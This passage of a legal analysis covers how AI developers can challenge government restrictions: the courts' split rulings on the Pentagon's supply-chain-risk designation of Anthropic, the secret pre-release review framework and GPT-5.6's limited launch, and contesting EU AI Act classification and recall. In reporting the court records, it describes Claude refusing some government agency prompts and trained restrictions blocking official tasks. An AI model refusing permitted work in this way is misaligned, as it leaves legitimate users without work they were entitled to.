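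In the TikTok case, though, Congress acted after a long debate and gave the company 270 days to sell. The park officials had published criteria, and applicants could challenge a refusal in court. Neither case involved an official who could stop a product the same day under a standard as loose as "unacceptable risk". The Ninth Circuit panel objected to that kind of discretion in *Bernstein*, and the Supreme Court has often disapproved of it even when the rule did not target any particular message.

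Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a restriction on either published weights or paid access as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing scheme that can be lawful with proper safeguards. By contrast, they expect courts would presume that classifying AI research as secret is unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They are optimistic about a licensing scheme for models because they assume it would include procedural safeguards. Commerce had no such scheme in June, so their argument gives little support to the letter.

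Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This would also be sensible for the government, since a court that later decided weights were speech would have less reason to strike the system down. But a judge would have to assess a technical danger in days or weeks. If she wrongly let a developer publish the weights, nobody could take them back, whereas a film censorship board could tolerate losing in court.

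The risk of a mistake is greatest for published weights, but the free speech claim is also strongest there. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Anthropic keeps its models' weights secret and sells their outputs, so its claim would rest mainly on those outputs, whose status as speech is uncertain. Commerce has so far avoided a direct test of the claim for published weights, because the EAR exempt published software and the 2025 framework exempted published weights.

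## What did the courts decide about Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation?

Unlike Commerce, the Pentagon has had to defend a security measure against Anthropic in court, and the two courts that have ruled on it disagreed. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger the government's computer systems. Such a designation targets a company rather than a model, so it covered everything Anthropic and its affiliates sell. The general public could still use all of these products.

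Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes at once. Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other on 25 September, by two votes to one.

### Two statutes

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code dates from 2010, when Congress feared that the global trade in computer equipment had left military networks open to attack. It lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or commanding troops. Section 4713 of Title 41, added by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

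| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | None required | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and then as soon as practicable |
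| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down | Upheld |

Under section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and inform congressional committees, but does not have to hear from the supplier. Lin supposed that Congress left out the usual safeguards for contractors because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no due process rights. Anthropic is American, so it had a constitutional right to due process even though the statute did not provide for it.

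Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the review procedures are separate (Mayer Brown, 2026). Section 4713 may also leave a supplier without any quick remedy. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the Justice Department argued that the D.C. Circuit cannot suspend an exclusion during a case because Congress did not expressly authorize it to. The judges refused the suspension on other grounds, without deciding that question. Anthropic then waited until September for a ruling on a petition it had filed on 9 March.

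### From a contract dispute to a security finding

Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

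In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months, and both sides also argued their case in public.

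Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said the Pentagon would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

President Trump responded the next afternoon on Truth Social by telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have included work unrelated to defence.

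The Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo by Michael dated 2 March. Anthropic received notice of the designations on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Lin's ruling

In March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The main claim she rejected was that Trump's order was ultra vires, or beyond his legal authority, even though she thought the government's conduct was "illegal and baseless."

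Her most important finding was retaliation. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish someone for protected speech, and a company that alleges this must show three things:

- it engaged in protected speech or conduct;
- the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing;
- the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government must then prove that it would have done the same without that motive, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

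Lin found the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" the day after Amodei's statement. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised its risk level. The Pentagon replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. But Anthropic had kept similar limits for two years without anyone calling them a risk, and Lin found no discussion of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public.

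One step in Lin's reasoning is weaker. The government's lawyers had said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company the designation. But on 24 February Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted them. That offer is good evidence for the government that the refusal was a reason for the designation, even if the publicity was another.

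She also rejected the security case on its facts. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it couldn't. It delivers a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test, and after that it cannot see, alter or shut down the model. The government stopped pressing the point and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the Pentagon's distrust of the company to support its case.

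Because of this mistake, Lin thought a hearing beforehand would have been worthwhile. Anthropic could easily have explained how its models work, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin saw no urgency that justified skipping the hearing. She based Anthropic's due process interest on the damaging label together with the lost right to compete for government work. The D.C. Circuit had accepted that combination nine days earlier in a case brought by Hesai, which is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon also conceded procedural errors under section 3252, and its file did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered.

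Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

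The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. When it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judges asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Lin's findings about the deployed model mostly answered that question for the period after delivery.

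In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority based its decision on what happens before Claude is delivered. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude with restrictions on uses the company wants to prevent. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority found "ample support" for treating this as a security risk under the statute.

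Under section 4713, the risk can come from "any person", so the majority did not have to regard Anthropic as an adversary, as section 3252 would have required.

The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about its exclusion and the reasons, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. However, Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that the formal determination, dated 3 March, did not reach it until 19 March. Anthropic asked the Pentagon on 17 April to rescind the designation, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. The Pentagon refused in early June, and Anthropic complained that it should have heard sooner, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. Anthropic therefore waited about seven weeks for a decision, which was made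 by the same department that had excluded it.

Whether the Pentagon could postpone notice depended on urgency. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges in May that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon had at the same time required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. These positions are compatible, because the military might need to immediately stop increasing its dependence on a supplier and still take months to replace it. But the negotiations had begun the previous autumn, and nobody has explained why the Pentagon could not have sent Anthropic Michael's four pages a few days before acting on them.

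The retaliation claim failed because, in the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin found a somewhat different motive, that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising the Pentagon over that term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse summary says she argued that Anthropic did meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, but it almost certainly omits a "not", because that argument would support the majority. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's reading of the definition. He says the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's discussions of the law point to a different kind of threat.

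### The request for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full court instead of three judges. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and reply that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

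Full courts rehear few cases. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks this one has a good chance, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The rehearing request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in the work the exclusion covers, whatever Lin decided about section 3252.

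This case matters more to other suppliers than Lin's does. Only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under section 4713, so no other appeals court can interpret that section differently.

### How the courts read the same evidence

Both courts knew that Claude had sometimes refused government work. Lin describes a 2025 incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version Anthropic makes for national security customers. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw this as a resolved customer complaint with no sign of malice, but the D.C. Circuit majority counted such refusals as proof that the company's restrictions can block official tasks.

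Lin and the majority differed in the same way over the overseas operation. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a comment to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The majority cared most that a dispute had arisen during an operation at all.

Both readings are reasonable because the courts asked different questions. Lin asked whether any evidence showed that Anthropic would sabotage its own product, and none did. The majority asked whether a military commander could be sure that Claude would do what he needed, and he could not be entirely sure. Courts have little reason to defer to the government on whether a company can switch off a model remotely, since engineers can settle that. They defer much more readily on how much uncertainty the military should tolerate. A government that wants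 to restrict an AI developer will therefore do better in court if it describes the danger as a prediction.

The measures also differed in breadth. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendors, but she rejected an order that reached agencies with no security role and contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. She found that the order used the government's power over the public and was not a purchasing decision, so the more lenient free speech test for public employees and contractors did not apply. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from one department's supply chain, which is much closer to an ordinary decision not to buy. If both courts had reviewed the same measure, they probably would still have disagreed, though perhaps less.

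### Proving an improper motive

Retaliation is an attractive claim for a developer because it does not require the court to decide how dangerous a model is. It is a constitutional claim, so section 4821 would not bar it in a challenge to an export control. Lin could also consider sworn statements and emails outside the government's official file, which judges usually cannot do when they review an agency's reasoning.

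Other companies and individuals have won on similar grounds. Just Security groups Lin's decision with cases in which judges blocked orders penalising law firms for representing the President's adversaries. It also cites a case in which a judge restored the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that the government had revoked it in retaliation for his work.

But Anthropic had unusually good evidence of retaliation. The President and the Defense Secretary had announced the punishment in insulting social media posts before the Pentagon completed the paperwork. More careful officials would have left a judge much less evidence. Someone alleging that the June 12 letter was retaliation could cite the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, but Lutnick's stated reason was foreign military intelligence, not anything Anthropic had said.

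Even strong evidence of anger may not be enough when the government also has a plausible security reason. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and he would not answer yes or no. In most real cases, the company will have both criticised the government and refused something it wanted, and the result will depend on which of the two the judge thinks would have been enough by itself to make the government act.

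## Can a developer contest a restriction it has agreed to?

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because Hegseth had formally designated it a supply-chain risk over its objections. A developer that agrees to a restriction usually has no formal decision to challenge in court. In June 2026, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. At the time, the government was setting up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release, under an executive order from President Trump.

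### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn which threshold its model crossed. The threshold in BIS's 2025 framework, by contrast, was public.

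The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public could wait longer. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

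Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading that section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including Commerce's power over exports, and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. If officials turned the programme into a licensing system, a developer could not sue them for breaking section 3(c) and would need a claim under a statute or the Constitution. The order also provides no appeal against the NSA director's decision that a model is covered.

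### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Outsiders know of the framework's contents mostly from people who attended briefings on 4 August. Based on their accounts, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open models. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly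 ready for release.

The White House did not let people at the briefing scan or photograph the document, so companies are relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summarised the document's definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". A developer that thinks officials have gone beyond the framework therefore can't quote the passage it thinks they have breached. Companies that were not invited know even less, and Semafor reported industry concerns that they might not join because of this.

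Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion had sued over the June 12 letter, filed a statement in support (case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework (*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold, 2026).

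On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index of withheld documents lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified material. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, though somebody may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

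Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the programme's legal authority. The government listed only a draft executive order from 24 May, which it withheld. Officials may have no other document that ties the programme to a statute, perhaps because their lawyers thought a voluntary programme didn't need one.

The other 28 records are emails and one Commerce letter, dated 25 June to 17 September, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The government therefore has written decisions about access, but a customer left off a list cannot see them.

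### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one run by the National Cyber Director and the other in charge of science and technology policy, wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to government-approved partners at first, and they asked OpenAI to release it that way. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. The framework was still more than a month from completion.

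OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities and was limiting the preview at their request. It objected to the arrangement in the same post, saying it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. It had agreed because it considered this the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

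Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his own post with "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk in the company's tests. The model found bugs in the code behind Chrome and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack on its own. On one test of writing exploits, it roughly matched Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Officials may have had good reasons to be cautious about a model that strong, but they published no assessment that anyone could compare with OpenAI's.

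| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce | Two White House offices |
| Form | A letter imposing a licence requirement | A request |
| Public reason | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Security concerns |
| Effect | Everyone lost models already in use | Most customers waited for a new model |
| Length | 18 days | 12 days to the reported clearance |
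| Developer's position | Opposed it | Agreed, with stated reservations |

### Why a judge might have nothing to review

Section 4821 bars most APA lawsuits over export controls, but the White House offices did not make their request under ECRA, so the bar should not apply. OpenAI would still have had to show final agency action, meaning a decision that completes an agency's process and has legal consequences. A request that a company is free to refuse has no such consequences. Courts sometimes treat supposedly optional guidance as binding when an agency enforces it in practice, but OpenAI would have needed evidence that officials would punish a refusal.

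It might also have lacked a record, because a request made in a few calls may leave a judge almost no documents to review. Protect Democracy made a related point in its *Complaint* (2026), that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." OpenAI at least knew what officials had asked, but its customers and competitors did not know the terms.

A developer that agrees to wait has also chosen part of its own loss, which weakens its standing to sue. Customers must instead show that the government caused the developer's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Customers shut out of GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence, since OpenAI publicly attributed the restriction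 to the government. But the restriction was short, and most of them, unlike Legion, had not lost a model they were already using.

A developer can still withdraw its consent and launch. Officials must then either accept the launch or use a formal power, and the developer could contest an order. But an order after launch takes away a product that customers have begun to rely on, while agreeing to wait may delay the launch by two weeks. After what happened to Anthropic, most companies would choose to wait, so courts may see few cases that test how voluntary the programme is.

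### When a request is really a threat

The First Amendment bars officials from using threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully censor directly. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked the distributor in advance for his cooperation, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and sent the lists to the police. He stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful censorship, because people do not lightly ignore veiled threats of prosecution.

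The publishers, not the distributor, brought that case. The justices let them sue partly because a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court. Customers of an AI developer could make a similar argument when the developer prefers to stay on good terms with the government, though they would need a speech interest of their own.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if proven, was unlawful coercion. Vullo could criticise the NRA and urge companies to drop it, but she could not use her enforcement powers to make them do so. The justices considered her authority, her wording, how the companies understood her,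 and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. An appeals court later ruled that she was immune from damages, so even a plaintiff with a strong coercion claim may not receive compensation.

The evidence that the GPT-5.6 request was coercive is mixed. The White House offices that made it do not issue export licences, but the Rhode Island commission could not prosecute anyone either, and Commerce was restricting OpenAI's main rival at the time. OpenAI said it was following the strongest path to a wider release, which could be a business judgement or a sign that it feared something worse. Nobody has published a message in which an official threatened the company. A developer that received a request after July would have a stronger case for coercion, because Kessler told Congress that month that companies now knew what BIS could do if they stayed outside the programme.

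The larger difficulty is that both precedents concern officials who wanted to suppress particular ideas, while White House officials were worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer systems. Outside the law of speech, the government often asks companies to do voluntarily what it could order them to do. A food company may recall contaminated spinach because it knows the Food and Drug Administration could order a recall, and judges do not usually see that as coercion. If officials made clearance depend on how a model answers political questions, *Bantam Books* would be a much closer precedent. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could make such demands in secret.

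### What cooperation does well

The comparison between GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 gives the government's defenders a good argument. Asking OpenAI to start with a small group took no existing tool away from customers, and the list of partners could grow without a new legal instrument. OpenAI and the officials needed only to agree, so they did not have to settle whether remote use is an export. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP.

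Cooperation also lets officials discuss classified threats with the few people at a company who can act on them. A public hearing might reveal which weaknesses the government already knows about. A statute written within weeks of the Mythos announcement might have committed regulators to a test that the next generation of models made useless. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, without new legislation. But the institute also warns that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for later administrations.

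These arguments justify keeping discussions about a particular model private. They give much less reason to hide the procedure for those discussions, since the order already keeps the benchmark and the threshold for coverage classified. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Publishing the seven pages with sensitive details removed would let a developer check whether officials were following their own process, and would not delay a review.

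### Licensing, or the start of a workable system?

Critics who call the programme a licensing system point to how it operates. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step created such a system but that the steps together amount to one. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to unchecked presidential control. It imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders would have no obvious way to find out. The criticism isn't confined to the left. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the programme a "de facto licensing regime".

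Just Security published a more reassuring legal argument that courts would quickly block any permit requirement without a statute behind it. This is probably right if officials write the requirement down and enforce it, but the argument offers little help to a developer that agrees to wait after a phone call.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful about the order. It treats the benchmark as the groundwork for a workable mandatory system, because the government must be able to measure when a model becomes dangerous before it can regulate sensibly. Commerce and Anthropic lacked such a measure in June.

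The two views are compatible, since an administration can build a useful test and still use it as an unofficial licence. They differ most over whether officials know what they want from developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Officials have since written a framework, partly answering that criticism. But in September, people who had dealt with the framework were still unsure which models it covered, whom to approach and who would review a submission. A developer in that position can hardly tell whether a request to delay its model follows the rules it agreed to.

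## How can a developer contest a classification under the EU AI Act?

A developer can look up the rules that EU officials would apply to its model. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies the most capable general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) as models with systemic risk. A developer can dispute this classification when it notifies the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can go to the EU courts if it loses. The classification adds duties but does not stop the model from being sold. The Commission can also take a model off the market, in which case the developer may have much less time to object.

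### Which models belong to the class

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold BIS set in 2025. Developers of models in this class must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

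These duties apply to any developer that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission counts access over the internet as supply, so the duties apply whether or not remote use is an export.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment delayed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a category separate from general-purpose models, and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. The articles on classification and recall are unchanged in the official text as of 27 July.

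### Notifying the Commission and objecting

Suppose a developer sets the computing budget for a new model on 1 March 2027 and expects to use 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Article 52 of the AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model will pass the threshold, so this developer must do so by 15 March, even if training has not begun.

The developer can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe what might persuade it. The developer should compare its forecast benchmark results with those of the leading models, because the Commission judges whether a model is among the "most advanced" by comparing it with the models that exist at the time. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the computation threshold. The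 developer of a model only 40 per cent over the threshold should have a good case in 2027, when the leading developers will probably be using many times more computation.

Safeguards do not help a developer contest a classification. The Commission holds that a dangerous model with good filters still poses a systemic risk, and that the filters are part of the developer's duty to reduce that risk. The new classifier that got Fable 5 back online in the United States would not have removed it from the EU's systemic-risk category.

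The developer has to prove its case, and its duties continue while it waits. If the Commission intends to refuse, it must first send a draft decision and let the developer see the file and respond, and it must give reasons in the final decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of this, so a developer could spend months complying with duties it thinks should not apply to it. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the duties end when it tells the developer so, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

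### Designation and reassessment

The Lyon developer's model could have ended up in the class even if its training had used only 8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It applies criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses in the EU use it. This lets the Commission act on a model that was trained with relatively little computation but turns out to be dangerous.

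If the Commission designated the model on 1 July 2027, the developer's duties would begin when it learned of the decision. From 1 January 2028 the developer could ask for a reassessment, but it would need "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the decision. A new generation of much stronger models might qualify. The developer would have to go to court to claim that the Commission made a mistake in July, because that would not be a new reason. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

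Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission has designated using the criteria in Annex XIII. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold, and whose objection then failed, does not seem to have a right to ask again, even if newer models far surpass its own. The Commission could presumably still choose to reconsider.

The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date. Competitors could learn from the list roughly where the Commission draws the line, which they could not do from the June 12 letter.

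### Taking a model off the market

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict a model's supply, withdraw the model or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but by analogy, withdrawing a model would stop further supply and recalling it would also end existing use. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

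Article 93 oddly sets a looser condition for requesting a recall than for requesting safeguards. Before the Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards that reduce a systemic risk, it must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect comparable evidence for a recall, the more drastic step.

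The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this dialogue as the usual first step, though the Act leaves the choice to the AI Office.

Article 94 gives developers their firmest protection by applying the procedural rights in an older product safety law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Before taking a measure, officials must give the developer at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the developer as soon as possible after acting and promptly review the measure. They must also state the exact grounds for any measure and explain how and by when the developer can challenge it.

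Suppose the Commission tells the Lyon developer on 7 February 2028 that it plans to recall the model because users can get it to write working attack code. The developer has until at least 21 February to answer, and its customers can keep using the model in the meantime. If the Commission considers the danger urgent, it can act on 7 February and hear the developer afterwards.

The Commission gave itself a further emergency power in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. As with Lutnick's power, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and the regulation sets no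 expiry date. But the Commission must find, at least at first sight, that the developer has infringed the Act. A newly discovered jailbreak is not necessarily an infringement, because the developer may have assessed and reduced the risk properly and still missed it.

A developer might also argue that the Commission had no authority to create this power. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but stopping sales is neither an evaluation nor a fine. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only adds a faster procedure. No court has considered the question.

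A developer may also find it difficult to contest the evidence. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the same access as the developer's own staff and require the developer to turn off logs that would record the testing. Turning off the logs makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the test, but it also means the developer depends on the Commission to disclose which prompts produced a bad result.

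A developer facing a fine has more detailed rights. It receives preliminary findings, can see the documents they cite, and has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the file without redactions. If the Lyon developer has a turnover of €300 million, its fine could not exceed €15 million, but a recall could end its business on 10 working days' notice. EU law gives everyone a general right to see their own file, which would help in a recall, but the detailed rules on access cover only fines.

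### Going to the EU courts

The EU courts can review any decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 169*. An Article 93 request very probably counts as a decision, because ignoring it can lead to a fine. OpenAI faced no such penalty when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

The developer sues in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The deadline is two months from notice of the decision, plus 10 days for distance under the court's rules, so the Lyon developer would have until mid-September 2027 to challenge the refusal of 1 July. The General Court has recently taken about a year and a half on average to decide a case, so a judgment might come in early 2029. An appeal to the Court of Justice could add another year or more, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

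Suing does not suspend the decision. The developer can ask the General Court's president for interim relief, but it must show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The president may also weigh the public interest. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable unless they threaten the company's survival, because money can compensate for them later. A start-up that had lost its only model might meet this test. Anthropic probably would not have met it in June 2026, and a developer that only had to do extra risk assessments almost certainly would not.

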